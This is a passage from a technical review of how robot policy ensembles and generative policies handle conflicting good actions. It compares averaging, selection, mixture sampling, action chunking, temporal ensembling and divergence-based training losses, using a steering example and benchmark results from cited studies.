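3. Give each candidate the score c = exp(−0.1·d), where d is the mean squared difference between its own predicted future and the average.
4. Execute the action chunk with the highest score.

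The rule averages predictions of the future but never actions. Ruan and colleagues assume that the average prediction is closer to what will happen than a single prediction, so a candidate close to the average is probably more reliable. In the running example, if the steering value stands in for the predicted future, the average is −0.10 and the closest proposal is actor 3's −0.45. The car passes safely on the left, with a value of 0.95.

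The averaging alternative computes weights from the same scores. Candidate i gets the weight exp(cᵢ/τ) divided by the sum of these terms over all eight candidates, where τ controls how strongly the best score dominates. In the car example, τ = 1 gives almost equal weights. The executed steering is −0.105, and the car crashes.

On RoboCasa, a set of 24 kitchen tasks for one arm, the weighted average succeeded in 64.9% of attempts and the selection rule in 67.3%. On RoboTwin 2.0, a set of about 50 tasks for two arms, the figures were 86.4% and 93.0%.

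These gaps combine the harm from averaging with the benefit of choosing a good candidate. A comparison with the unmodified policy isolates the harm better:

| Study | Benchmark | Unmodified policy | Averaged action | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Push-T | 97 | 95 | −2 |
| Pan and colleagues | Kitchen | 99 | 97 | −2 |
| Pan and colleagues | Tool-Hang | 80 | 76 | −4 |
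| Zhou and colleagues | RoboCasa-GR1 | 40.63 | 43.23 | +2.61 |
| Zhou and colleagues | LIBERO | 97.250 | 97.325 | +0.075 |
| Zhou and colleagues | LIBERO-10 | 96 | 98 | +2 |
| Ruan and colleagues | RoboCasa | 66.6 | 64.9 | −1.7 |
| Ruan and colleagues | RoboTwin 2.0 | 90.2 | 86.4 | −3.8 |

Averaging did worse than the unmodified policy in five of the eight comparisons. Ruan and colleagues' main results come from 50 attempts per task on RoboCasa and ten on RoboTwin 2.0. If the averaging test used the same numbers of attempts, chance could easily explain the 1.7-point loss on RoboCasa, and the 3.8-point loss on RoboTwin 2.0 is borderline. The 6.6-point gap between averaging and selection on RoboTwin 2.0 is too large for chance to explain.

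Ruan and colleagues offer two explanations, which they did not test separately. One is that rotations do not average like ordinary numbers. The other is that the candidates may represent different plans, such as approaching an object from different directions, so their average may match none of the predicted futures.

Rotations alone seem unlikely to explain the difference between the studies, because Zhou and colleagues also averaged all the numbers in robot actions directly and found no loss. Rotations could explain it only if the policies represent them differently, for example as large absolute orientations in one case and small steps in the other. The type of model cannot be the whole reason either, because Cosmos3-Nano also predicts future video together with its actions.

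Different plans are a plausible cause on RoboTwin 2.0, where a robot can often start a task with either arm. But some of the benchmark's instructions specify the arm, which removes that choice.

### A policy may already have chosen a side

Averaging samples from one policy is harmless if they all follow the same plan, even when the training data contain two plans. In *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether samples follow the same plan in diffusion policies, which turn random noise into an action by removing the noise in steps. They used a version of the block-pushing task Push-T in which the block starts half a turn from its target, and turning it clockwise is as good as turning it anticlockwise.

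Zhang and colleagues paired every demonstration in a training batch with its mirror image, so both directions appeared equally often. They trained ten policies from different random starting points and ran each one 50 times. Even with this balance, a policy used its less frequent direction in only 2.40% of runs on average, and eight of the ten never used it.

The problem comes from what the network learns, not from diffusion itself. When Zhang and colleagues calculated the denoising steps directly from the demonstrations, without a trained network, the procedure produced both directions about equally often. From the same 256 noise samples, it reached 174 different demonstrated action chunks, while the trained policies reached 2.6 on average.

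They trace the problem to the random pairing of noise with actions during training. After the procedure adds noise, actions from the two modes can look nearly the same. The network then learns an averaged response to them, and small accidents of training can tip the final action to one side. Their remedy matches the noise samples in each batch to the actions so that the total distance between them is as small as possible. Each mode then tends to get its own region of noise. The results for tasks with two modes were:

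| Task | Rarer mode before | Rarer mode after | Task score before | Task score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 2.40% | 35.00% | 95.16% | 95.39% |
| Stack Blocks | 3.33% | 20.00% | 96.67% | 96.67% |
| Place Bread | 4.44% | 33.33% | 100% | 97.78% |
| Fruit-to-Plate (real robot) | 0% | 50% | 75% | 60% |
| Can-to-Bin (real robot) | 0% | 50% | 100% | 90% |

The Push-T score is how much of the target the block covers, and the others are success rates. The real-robot figures come from one training run per method. In two other simulated tasks with four modes each, ordinary training lost one mode completely. The remedy restored it, but overall success fell, from 86.67% to 73.33% in the worse case, where the restored mode succeeded only 40% of the time.

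This loss of variety makes averaging a policy's samples less harmful. Suppose a steering policy's samples are either −0.5 (left) or +0.5 (right), and a share r of them are +0.5. The mean of many samples is −0.5 + r. If r is 2.4%, the car steers at −0.476 and passes the obstacle safely. If r is 35%, it steers at −0.15 and hits the obstacle. A generative policy that better preserves the variety in its demonstrations can therefore be more dangerous to average.

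The result from Zhang and colleagues fits the Push-T finding of Pan and colleagues, in which all samples went to one side of a symmetric block. However, Zhang and colleagues did not test averaging, and their percentages count whole runs, not samples at a single moment. Their result also means that a successful averaging test does not show that the demonstrations contained only one strategy.

### Similar training does not guarantee agreement

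Ensemble members that learn from the same data can still disagree. Zhang and colleagues' ten policies all learned from the same demonstrations, but different policies favoured different directions. Samples from any one of them mostly agree, while two of the policies may disagree every time. ED2 gives some evidence that shared data can lead to agreement, since its average worked when all the actors had helped collect the data.

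Averaging is therefore more dangerous across separately trained actors than across repeated samples from one actor. In the previous section's example, where five steering actors each settle on one side independently, averaging them causes a crash in 58% of ensembles. Averaging many samples from just one of those actors never causes a crash. Pan, Zhou and their colleagues tested only repeated samples from one actor.

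Scarce data can also make the members' actions differ in states that don't have several distinct good actions, as in the lunar-landing task of Nüßlein and colleagues. They report that the average is more often worse than every member's proposed action in states where those actions differ widely.

Their method, Swarm Behavior Cloning, still executes the mean but trains the networks to resemble one another internally. For a demonstrated action a in state s, the training loss is

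Σᵢ (πᵢ(s) − a)² + τ · Σₖ Σ_{i<j} (hᵢₖ(s) − hⱼₖ(s))².

The first sum penalises each network's error. The second penalises differences between the internal activations hᵢₖ and hⱼₖ of networks i and j at layer k, and τ sets the strength of that penalty.

Nüßlein and colleagues tested the method in eight simulated environments, with one to eight expert episodes as training data and five repetitions. They scaled the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the expert gets 1. On HalfCheetah with eight episodes, the new method scored 0.72 and an ordinary averaged ensemble scored 0.17. In the other environments, it was almost never worse than the ensemble.

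The size of the gain suggests that disagreement can hurt performance even when all members imitate one expert. It does not prove that bad midpoints caused the low score, because the extra penalty also changes what each network learns and may improve the individual policies. In most of the environments, the ordinary ensemble still did better than a single cloned policy, even though its members sometimes diverged.

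### Few benchmarks contain a lasting fork

Pan and colleagues compared generative policies with regression policies on 28 benchmarks. A regression policy outputs one action and learns by minimising squared error, which pulls it towards the average of conflicting demonstrations. If demonstrations often contained different good actions whose average was bad, regression policies should often fail. When both kinds of policy used the same network designs, the generative policies were more than 5% better on only a few tasks, most of which demand high precision.

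To check whether conflicting demonstrations caused the remaining gap on Tool-Hang, Pan and colleagues replaced the human demonstrations with data from a policy that always gives the same action for the same observation. The generative policies' lead shrank from 20 points (78% against 58%) to 8 points (72% against 64%), partly because they did slightly worse on the new data. Pan and colleagues accept that the human data may contain some hidden multimodality, but argue that it cannot explain the whole gap.

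Results from Zhou and colleagues support the same conclusion. They trained policies to output a single action chunk, giving less weight to unusually large errors during training. Such a policy cannot represent two plans for the same observation. Even so, GR00T N1.7 fine-tuned this way for RoboCasa-GR1 succeeded in 50.01% of attempts, compared with 42.34% for the generative version. They recommend the method only for tasks with limited multimodality.

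Human demonstrations vary, but few forks show up in the data. Pan and colleagues argue that this is because robot observations contain many numbers and demonstrations are few, so the data rarely contain two conflicting actions for nearly the same observation. A network can then learn to go left in one state and right in a slightly different one. In Kitchen, the regression policies completed the subtasks in about as many different orders as the generative policies, because small differences in what the robot observed led to different choices.

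A sharp switch of this kind makes repeated samples agree, but two separately trained policies may switch in different places. Suppose one steering policy changes sides when the car is 2 cm left of centre, and another when it is 3 cm right of centre. They disagree only in the 5 cm between those positions. If few test runs pass through that strip, failures there barely lower the average score. For example, if 5% of runs pass through it and averaging causes half of those to fail, the success rate drops by 2.5 percentage points. The RoboCasa-GR1 comparison could not reliably detect a loss that small.

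### Replanning can undo a bad average

A robot may recover from a poor action if it chooses a new one soon afterward. Suppose the car is still far from the obstacle and each actor prefers the side nearer to the car's current position. Averaged steering of −0.10 moves the car slightly to the left. At the next decision, the actors that preferred the right may switch to the left, and the ensemble may agree before the car reaches the obstacle.

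Replanning helps less if each actor always prefers the same side. If actors 4 and 5 always go right, the next average will again be close to −0.10. Replanning also comes too late if a single action does irreversible damage, for example by knocking over a glass.

The length of the executed chunk matters for the same reason. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, GR00T N1.7 executed 8 actions before predicting again, π0.5 executed 10 and Cosmos3-Nano executed 16. Each model used the same interval with and without averaging, so the comparison is fair, but it is unclear how much frequent correction helped keep averaging harmless.

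### What a decisive test would need

A decisive test would start from states where the policies are known to prefer different good actions. In a simulator that can save and restore states, a researcher can execute each policy's proposed action and the average of those actions from the same state, then check whether the average does worse than every proposal. Finding two clusters of proposed actions is not enough to show that averaging does harm, because the action between them may also work.

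Such a test would also need far fewer attempts than a general benchmark. When the success rate is near 50%, a benchmark needs about 10,000 attempts per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-percentage-point loss. At a real fork, where the policies prefer different good actions, averaging might cut success from 95% to 40%, and a few dozen attempts would be enough to detect a drop that large.

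The ensembles should include repeated samples from one policy and separately trained policies. Zhang and colleagues' Push-T policies would suit this well because the frequency of each direction is already known. If the explanation above is right, averaging samples from one of the original policies should do little harm. Averaging policies that turn the block in opposite directions, or samples from a policy that still turns it either way, should do much more.

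The basic test should compare the average with one proposal drawn at random from the same set. Ruan and colleagues compared the average only with the best-scoring proposal, which mixes the effect of averaging with the effect of selecting by score. Adding an average within each cluster would separate harmless noise reduction from harmful blending of plans. Repeating the test with a proper method for averaging rotations would isolate errors caused by how rotations are represented, and varying the number of actions executed between predictions would measure how much of the harm replanning corrects.

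## Drawing from a mixture and keeping to the draw

A system can pick one member at random and execute its action unchanged instead of averaging all the members' actions. This amounts to drawing from a *mixture*, and it rules out compromise actions for any single decision. But a system that draws again at every step may steer left, then right, and still end up in the middle. To avoid this, it has to keep to its draw for a while, which makes it slower to react.

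### Averaging distributions instead of actions

Suppose member i chooses action a with probability density pᵢ(a) and has weight wᵢ. The mixture has the density

p(a) = w₁p₁(a) + … + w_N p_N(a).

A mixture averages the actors' probability distributions rather than their actions. If each of the five steering actors makes a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05, the mixture has peaks near −0.5 and +0.5, with almost no probability between them. The mean of the five actions is instead distributed narrowly around −0.10, in the middle of the pit.

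The expected value of a draw is the weighted average of the members' values, w₁Q(a₁) + … + w_N Q(a_N). For the five actors, that is 0.96, compared with −10 for the averaged action. A draw's value is never below the worst member's or above the best member's, which here is 1.00.

Where the value is concave, averaging does at least as well as drawing. On the empty road, for example, drawing loses the whole gain from averaging because the members' errors don't cancel. A system that could distinguish the two groups of actors could draw one group and then average the actions within it, for an expected value of 0.98.

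The whole action must also come from a single draw, because parts taken from different members, such as speed from one and curvature from another at the junction, may not fit together. Choosing by lottery also offers a way around the theorem in the later section on continuous rules.

### Redrawing at every step

Suppose the car makes ten steering decisions before it reaches the obstacle, and it clears the obstacle only if the ten values add up to at least 3 on one side. If it draws each decision independently, it gets −0.5 (left) with probability 0.6 or +0.5 (right) with probability 0.4. With L lefts the total is 5 − L, so the car needs at least eight lefts, which has probability 16.7%, or at least eight rights, which has probability 1.2%. About 18% of runs therefore clear the obstacle. If the car instead keeps its first draw for all ten decisions, the total is −5 or +5 and every run clears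 the obstacle.

Holding each draw for part of the way helps partly:

| Steps per draw | Number of draws | Runs that clear |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 18% |
| 2 | 5 | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 52% |
| 10 | 1 | 100% |

More frequent decisions make redrawing worse. The average of many draws settles near −0.10, so redrawing very often has nearly the same effect as averaging the actions. With 100 decisions and a required total of 30, fewer than one run in 10,000 clears.

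The calculation pessimistically assumes that the odds stay the same as the car moves. If the policy instead always continued to one side once the total reached 1 on that side, about 89% of the ten-step runs would clear. Redrawing is most harmful when the robot's observation does not show which plan it has begun.

Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023) described this failure in *Diffusion Policy*, the paper that introduced diffusion policies. In the block-pushing task Push-T, they started several trained policies from a state where the robot could go round either side of the block, and ran them for 40 steps. BET, which predicted single actions, failed to commit to a side. Two others favoured one side. The diffusion policy, which predicts a sequence of actions at once, used both sides across runs but kept to one within each run.

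The benchmark scores in that paper are weaker evidence for commitment. In a task that involves pushing two blocks into two squares in any order, BET placed both blocks in 71% of runs, and a diffusion policy built on a transformer did so in 94%. But a diffusion policy built on a convolutional network placed both in only 11%, although it also predicted action sequences.

The Push-T results of Pan, Zhang and their colleagues in the previous section suggest that many diffusion policies use only one side. Such a policy cannot alternate between sides, however often it redraws. Some of the steadiness people attribute to action sequences may therefore come from lost variety. This does not explain the example from Chi and colleagues, where both sides appear.

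### Ways to hold a draw

The simplest way to keep to a draw is to let one member control a whole episode, as Januszewski and colleagues did while training their five walking-robot actors. This suits separately trained actors that each have a settled preference.

A single stochastic policy has no members to pick from, but it can use a *latent variable*, a hidden input that sets the style of behaviour. When Zhao and colleagues trained their two-armed robot, a second network compressed each demonstrated action sequence into a style variable z, and the policy learned to reproduce the sequence from z and the observation. When the robot ran, they fixed z at zero, the mean of its assumed distribution, so the robot always acts in the same style. The training does not guarantee that any demonstrator used that style.

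A recurrent network can store a choice in its memory and carry it from one step to the next. In the comparison by Chi and colleagues, the recurrent policy was one of the two that favoured one side, so its random draws added little variety.

A robot that executes a chunk of actions keeps to one draw until the chunk ends. Without temporal ensembling, average success on two simulated tasks rose from 1% to 44% when Zhao and colleagues raised the chunk length from 1 step to 100, or two seconds of motion. Success fell slightly at 200 and 400 steps, which they attributed to slow reactions and the difficulty of predicting long sequences. Chunks also help a robot explore. *Reinforcement Learning with Action Chunking* (2025) reports that a robot arm that learned with chunks moved further between measurements, and paused less, than one that chose single actions.

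The next chunk may still go to the other side. *WarmPrior* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reduces this risk for flow policies, which are closely related to diffusion policies. It generates each new chunk by starting from the previous one, or from the policy's earlier forecast of the coming steps, with added noise of scale σ, rather than from pure noise. A smaller σ keeps the new chunk closer to the old plan and leaves less room to change sides.

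Success on a difficult two-arm task rose from 16.3% to 24.3% when the forecast was used as the starting point. Kang and colleagues attribute much of their improvement to an easier path from noise to action, so the figures do not measure the benefit of commitment alone. Reusing the previous plan without retraining is less dependable. When Liu and colleagues tried it on seven simulated tasks, it helped slightly on average but hurt on three.

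### How temporal ensembling brings the midpoint back

At its usual setting, m = 0.01, temporal ensembling is close to a plain mean of the overlapping predictions. Suppose eight chunks overlap and each independently steers left with probability 0.6. The averaged steering leads into the pit unless at least seven of the eight agree, so it leads there 88.5% of the time.

Increasing m makes the weights more unequal but does not fix this. If the oldest prediction has the largest weight and m exceeds about 1.6, that prediction has more than 80% of the weight and always determines the side. But if the policy predicts a new chunk at every step, the oldest prediction comes from a different chunk each time, and the car alternates again.

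*Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) gives an example in which one action chunk passes above an obstacle and the next passes below it. Jumping from one to the other causes a violent acceleration. Averaging them smooths the jump but produces poor actions.

Black and colleagues also tested averaging on 12 fast simulated tasks that involve throwing, catching and balancing. For each task they trained six experts and recorded demonstrations from a mixture of them, so the data could contain several strategies. Temporal ensembling did poorly throughout, even with no computing delay, which they take as evidence that averaging valid actions produced invalid ones. On a real two-armed robot with an extra delay of 100 or 200 milliseconds, averaging caused oscillations strong enough to trigger the robot's protective stop. Outdated predictions may explain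 part of that failure.

Averaging predictions over time can also do harm when they don't come from rival plans. *Mixture of Horizons in Action Chunking* (2025) reports that a version that weights predictions by their similarity lowered the success rate of the robot model π0.5 on long tasks from 95.4% to 90.6%. The paper's explanation is that, for a precise policy, older predictions pull each action slightly away from the current best plan, and the errors build up. According to Jiang, the developers of π0, an earlier model in the same series, left out temporal ensembling after finding that it hurt performance.

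The method remains in use because it smooths motion with little computation. *NestDex* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a robot hand whose operator can reverse a grasp partway. When the operator reverses a grasp, the system deletes the stored predictions so that the abandoned motion cannot blend into the next one. Other designers change the averaging rule, and the section on voting covers Jiang's median version and a method called VOTE.

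### Chunking as an implicit ensemble

Keeping to one plan may not be the main reason that chunks work. A policy trained on chunks of k actions learns k ways to predict each action: from the current observation, from the observation one step earlier, and so on. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) regard such a policy as an implicit ensemble of k predictors with different delays.

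To separate this effect from commitment, they ran policies in five ways:

- **Newest only:** predict one action from the current observation.
- **Chunks:** execute several actions from one prediction.
- **Fixed delay:** at every step, use the prediction made a set number of steps ago.
- **Random delay:** draw a new delay at every step.
- **Average:** take the plain mean of the predictions over all the delays.

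The success rates, in per cent, include these:

| Benchmark | Newest only | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 | 92.7 |
| Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 | 80.6 |
| Transport | 3.3 | 12.6 | 7.9 | 12.1 | 12.2 |
| Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 | 42.2 |

Drawing a new delay at every step breaks up the chunks, yet it worked nearly as well as keeping them intact, or better. On three tasks with a real robot arm, with 50 attempts per method on each task, it worked as well or better. Lazzati and colleagues found little multimodality in their policies, so successive draws mostly continued the same plan. The steering calculation would lead us to expect very poor results because it assumes two lasting plans.

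Earlier observations help for two reasons. First, human demonstrators often pause before changing direction, and a policy given only the current observation cannot determine how long the pause has lasted. Across Libero-90, the observation from ten steps earlier predicted the demonstrator's action better than the current observation did. Second, earlier observations reflect fewer of the robot's accumulated errors.

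Tool Hang gives the clearest comparison of drawing with averaging. Using the same predictions, drawing succeeded 71.8% of the time and averaging 42.2%. Lazzati and colleagues conclude that the randomness matters but do not establish why. Pauses are one possible cause. If one prediction is to wait and another is to move, their mean is a slow movement that starts too early, a compromise in timing rather than direction.

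They also trained several policies separately and, at every step, drew both a policy and a delay. This method succeeded 86.4% of the time on Tool Hang and 38.4% on Transport, while a single policy that executed chunks succeeded 75.2% and 12.6% of the time. Redrawing among separate policies can therefore work very well when those policies do not follow different plans.

These experiments ran at 15 to 20 actions per second. At 50 to 60 actions per second, a fixed delay no longer matched chunking, but treating each group of five actions as one unit improved performance significantly. So commitment mattered at these higher rates, though only for about a tenth of a second at a time.

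### Making successive chunks agree

A robot can replan often and still keep its plan if each new chunk agrees with the last. The bidirectional decoding method of Liu and colleagues does this by selection. At every step it:

1. samples a batch of candidate chunks, 16 in the main tests;
2. measures how far each candidate lies from the previously chosen chunk over the steps they share, with less weight on later steps;
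3. adds a score that favours candidates close to the samples of a well-trained policy and far from those of a poorly trained one;
4. executes the first action of the candidate with the best total.

Selection works because a large batch is likely to contain a match. In the steering example, if the car last went right, the probability that none of 16 candidates goes right is 0.6¹⁶, or about once in 3,500 decisions.

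Across the seven simulated tasks, the method improved success by a relative 32% over redrawing a chunk at every step. Adding temporal averaging raised the gain to 46%. This fits the distinction between noise and modes, because once selection has made the chunks follow one plan, averaging mostly cancels errors. The method also takes more computing time. In a test on Push-T, a decision with 16 candidates took 25.9 milliseconds instead of 13.2.

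Real-time chunking (Black and colleagues) steers the generation of a single chunk. The policy generates the next chunk while the robot executes the current one. The method fixes the actions that the robot will have executed before the new chunk is ready and fills in the rest to fit them, the way image software fills a hole in a photograph.

In the paper's example of a 16-step chunk with a four-step delay, the first four actions have a weight of 1, the weights of the next seven fall from about 0.71 to 0.01, and the last five actions are unconstrained. At each stage of generation, the method estimates the finished chunk, compares it with the old one and moves it closer according to these weights. The gradual fall matters because a new chunk that matches only the first four actions can still switch sides.

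In simulation, real-time chunking was more robust to delay than bidirectional decoding. Black and colleagues also ran 480 episodes on a real robot across six tasks, including lighting a candle and folding shirts. Real-time chunking completed tasks fastest at every delay, and its lead was significant with 100 or 200 milliseconds added. The added delay did not slow it down. Generating a chunk took 97 milliseconds with real-time chunking and 76 without it, while bidirectional decoding with 16 candidates took 2.3 times as long as real-time chunking.

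### The costs of commitment

A robot that keeps to its plan reacts late when something changes. Liu and colleagues measured this on Push-T by adding random disturbances to the executed actions. The success rates, in per cent, were:

| Method | No disturbance | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execute whole chunks | 64.0 | 26.9 | 13.0 |
| Redraw at every step | 48.9 | 38.3 | 29.5 |
| Redraw with bidirectional decoding | 54.4 | 45.3 | 31.7 |

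Redrawing lowered the success rate by 15 points without disturbances but more than doubled it under strong ones. Selecting consistent chunks recovered part of that loss and kept the advantage when there were disturbances. No single length of commitment is therefore best. Chi and colleagues found that eight steps worked best for most of their tasks.

A policy can also vary how long it commits to a prediction within a task. *Temporal Action Selection for Action Chunking* (2025) trains a selector to execute one of several stored predictions instead of their average. In 800 successful runs of a furniture-assembly task, the selector chose newer predictions more often during grasping and insertion, when precision mattered most.

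The other danger is a bad draw. Suppose four of five actors steer at −0.5 and the fifth is faulty and steers straight ahead. With ten decisions and a required total of 3, the order of the methods reverses:

| Method | Left and right actors | One faulty actor |
|---|---|---|
| Average at every step | 0% clear | 100% clear |
| Redraw at every step | 18% clear | 97% clear |
| Keep the first draw | 100% clear | 80% clear |

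Keeping the draw lets the faulty actor control the whole run in one case out of five, whereas the other methods dilute its influence. It prevents switching between good plans, but it doesn't help when the drawn actor's plan is poor.

Continuing a previous plan also narrows the robot's options. Zoellner, O'Mahoney and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Reactive Real-Time Flow Policies via Asynchronous Distribution Alignment* by comparing chunks that continue a previous plan with chunks the same kind of policy generates afresh from the current observation. In one Tool Hang state, a version of real-time chunking that learns continuations during training covered only 14% of the fresh policy's range, while two sets of fresh samples covered about 85% of each other's range.

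They also prove that if the robot observes everything and its movements have predictable results, the two ranges match only when the past gives no further information about what the demonstrator will do next. Human demonstrations rarely meet that condition. A driver already passing on the left will probably continue on the left, so a chunk tied to that past includes only passing on the left. This keeps the car from switching sides, but leaves it no other option if a pedestrian steps out on the left.

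Zoellner and colleagues therefore postpone the choice until the latest observation arrives. Their policy prepares 32 varied candidate chunks while the robot finishes its current one, and a small network then picks one in about 12 milliseconds. The network ranks the candidates with a single bell curve, whose peak may lie between two good plans, but it cannot create a midpoint because it only chooses among finished chunks.

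On the RoboMimic benchmark, the method kept about 80% of the success of the original policy, which pauses to compute. This was roughly 30 percentage points more than earlier methods that compute while moving. Choosing among 32 candidates on RoboMimic added 17.2 points when the candidates were varied, but only 3.0 points when they came from real-time chunking. On LIBERO, the method matched the original policy, but varied candidates mattered much less, and selection added 13.1 points even to real-time chunking.

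## How the training loss chooses between the average and one peak

A designer can also resolve conflicts between good actions before the robot runs, by training one policy on the actions of many demonstrators or actors. The robot then needs no aggregation rule, but the result depends on the training loss. Some losses train the policy to output the average of the conflicting actions, and others train it to output one of the peaks in their distribution.

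### Mean, median and mode

Suppose the demonstrated actions a in one situation have the mean m, and the policy outputs u. The expected squared error is

E(a − u)² = E(a − m)² + (m − u)².

The algebra is the same as for the ambiguity decomposition. Only (m − u)² depends on the policy's action u, and it is smallest when u equals the average demonstrated action m. *Mixture Density Networks* (Bishop, 1994) derives the same result for a whole network. With unlimited data and enough flexibility, a network trained to minimize squared error outputs the average demonstrated action for each input.

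Suppose the five steering actors are the demonstrators. A network that steers at −0.50, a perfect action, has a mean squared error of 0.423. Steering at −0.10 reduces the error to 0.263, so training moves the network from a safe action to one that hits the obstacle.

Minimizing absolute error, |a − u|, gives the median instead. Moving u slightly to the right increases the error for every demonstration on its left and reduces it by the same amount for every demonstration on its right, so the total is lowest when half the demonstrations lie on each side. For the five actors, the median is −0.45, which is worth 0.95.

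This protection depends on a majority. If half the demonstrations are at −0.5 and half at +0.5, every u between them has the same mean absolute error, 0.5, so driving into the obstacle has the same loss as passing it. A slim majority may not be enough either. If each group has a standard deviation of 0.1 around its peak, the median is −0.40 when 60% of demonstrations are on the left, but −0.29, just inside the pit, when 51% are.

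A third loss is 0 if u lies within some small distance of the demonstrated action and 1 otherwise. The best u is therefore the one with the most demonstrations within that distance, which is approximately the mode.

| Loss | Best output | For the five actors | For an even split at ±0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Mean | −0.10 | 0 |
| Absolute error | Median | −0.45 | Anything from −0.5 to +0.5 |
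| Hit or miss within 0.1 | Mode | −0.55 to −0.50 | Within 0.1 of either peak |

Hit-or-miss loss gives the safest answers here, but it is hard to train on. A small change in u usually doesn't turn any misses into hits, so the loss has no slope for the training procedure to follow. Researchers therefore usually get a single peak by fitting a probability distribution instead.

### Two directions of divergence

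Let p(a) be the probability density of the demonstrated actions and q(a) the density of the policy's actions. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* measures how far apart two distributions are. It is zero only if they are the same, and it depends on their order:

- forward: D(p‖q) = ∫ p(a) · log(p(a)/q(a)) da
- reverse: D(q‖p) = ∫ q(a) · log(q(a)/p(a)) da

The forward direction averages over the demonstrators' actions and becomes very large if they often take an action that the policy almost never takes. The reverse direction averages over the policy's actions and becomes very large if the policy takes actions that the demonstrators almost never take.

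Suppose half the demonstrations follow a normal curve around −0.5 and half a normal curve around +0.5, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The policy must be a single normal curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Leaving out constants, its forward divergence is

log σ + E(a − μ)² / (2σ²),

where the expectation is over the demonstrations. For any fixed σ, this is squared error again, so the best μ is the mean of the demonstrations, 0. The best σ² is their variance around that mean, 0.1² + 0.5² = 0.26, which makes σ about 0.51.

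A car that executes the mean of this policy always hits the obstacle. If it samples its steering from the curve instead, it hits the obstacle about 44% of the time, and another 5% of samples fall outside the steering range. If it sampled from the demonstrators' distribution, it would hit the obstacle only 2.3% of the time.

In the reverse direction, the best single curve sits almost exactly on one of the two peaks. The demonstrators' density there is half the policy's, because half the demonstrations are at the other peak. The logarithm of the ratio of the policy's density to the demonstrators' is therefore log 2, or about 0.69, for nearly every action the policy takes. More generally, a policy that copies one well-separated peak containing a share w of the demonstrations has a reverse divergence of log(1/w).

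| Fitted curve | Forward divergence | Reverse divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, standard deviation 0.51 | 0.94 | 3.7 |
| Mean −0.5, standard deviation 0.1 | 24.3 | 0.69 |

The reverse direction is therefore called *mode-seeking*, whereas a forward fit of a single curve covers both peaks and everything between them. But the reverse direction does not always lead to a peak. In this example, the reverse divergence has a shallow local minimum of 3.3 for a curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.42. Training that starts from a wide curve near the centre can stop there, although either peak would give a much lower divergence.

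### Imitation as divergence minimisation

Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, used this distinction to explain why imitators crash. They argue that in many tasks a learner needs to copy only one of the demonstrators' strategies, and that popular methods blend them because of the divergence those methods minimise. For a convex function f, an *f-divergence* between the expert's distribution p and the learner's distribution q is

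D_f(p, q) = Σ q(x) · f(p(x)/q(x)).

Here x is a whole trajectory or, in practice, a pair of a state and an action. Different choices of f give different imitation methods:

| Divergence | f(u) | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Forward Kullback–Leibler | u · log u | Behaviour cloning, which fits the expert's actions directly |
| Jensen–Shannon | u · log u − (u + 1) · log((1 + u)/2) | GAIL, which trains a second network to distinguish the learner from the expert |
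| Total variation | ½ · \|u − 1\| | DAgger, which asks the expert to label states the learner visits |
| Reverse Kullback–Leibler | −log u | The method proposed by Ke and colleagues |

The match for DAgger is looser than the others, since its training reduces an upper bound on the total variation.

Ke and colleagues first compared the divergences on problems small enough to check every allowed policy. In one problem, the expert chooses action a or b with equal probability and never chooses c. The learner must either always choose a, always choose b, or follow a mixed policy M that chooses a and b with probability ε each and c otherwise. Minimizing the forward or Jensen–Shannon divergence gave M, while minimizing the reverse divergence gave a policy that always chooses the same good action.

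With ε = 0.1, M chooses the bad action 80% of the time, but its forward divergence is only log 5, or about 1.6. Always choosing a has an infinite forward divergence because it never produces b. In the reverse direction, the divergence is infinite for M and log 2 for always choosing a. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is lower for M than for always choosing a only if ε is above one quarter.

The other small problem was a grid of nine squares with an undesirable centre square. The expert demonstrated two routes around it. Again, the best policy under the reverse divergence took one route, while the best policies under the other two divergences blended both. Ke and colleagues got the same pattern when they replaced the exhaustive search with ordinary gradient training.

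Their larger tests, on six simulated robots, provide little evidence about blending because the demonstrations came from trained policies with a single mode. The reverse method achieved higher final rewards than GAIL on three robots and similar rewards on the other three. Both methods got stuck until Ke and colleagues added some of the task's true reward to the training signal, with a weight of 0.2.

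The difficulty arises because the reverse divergence depends on how likely the expert would be to take each of the learner's actions, but demonstrations show only what the expert did. The method must therefore estimate a ratio of densities, which can grow without limit as the expert's density approaches zero. Ke and colleagues note that a correct estimate may need exponentially many samples. Arumugam, Dey and colleagues (2020) followed up this work in *Reparameterized Variational Divergence Minimization for Stable Imitation*, which studies learners that see the expert's observations but not the actions. They found that minimising f-divergences through reinforcement learning was prone to numerical instability.

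The estimate is easier if the learner can query an expert about the states it visits. If the designer already knows what the expert avoids, Ke and colleagues suggest instead keeping the forward divergence and adding an explicit penalty for hitting obstacles. In the steering example, such a penalty would rule out the midpoint without needing a density ratio. Preferring the reverse divergence has nevertheless become common in imitation learning, and *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) adopts it on the grounds that averaging modes can be dangerous.

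### Robot arms with two solutions

The problem is much older than deep learning. A robot arm's joint angles determine its hand position, but several sets of joint angles can often produce the same position. A network that learns to predict joint angles from hand position therefore gets conflicting training examples. Ghahramani (1994), in *Solving inverse problems using an EM approach to density estimation*, credits Michael Jordan and David Rumelhart with pointing out in 1992 that this limits how far any direct least-squares method can reduce its error. Least squares learns the average of the correct answers, and if the set of correct answers is not convex, that average can fall outside it, however much data the network has.

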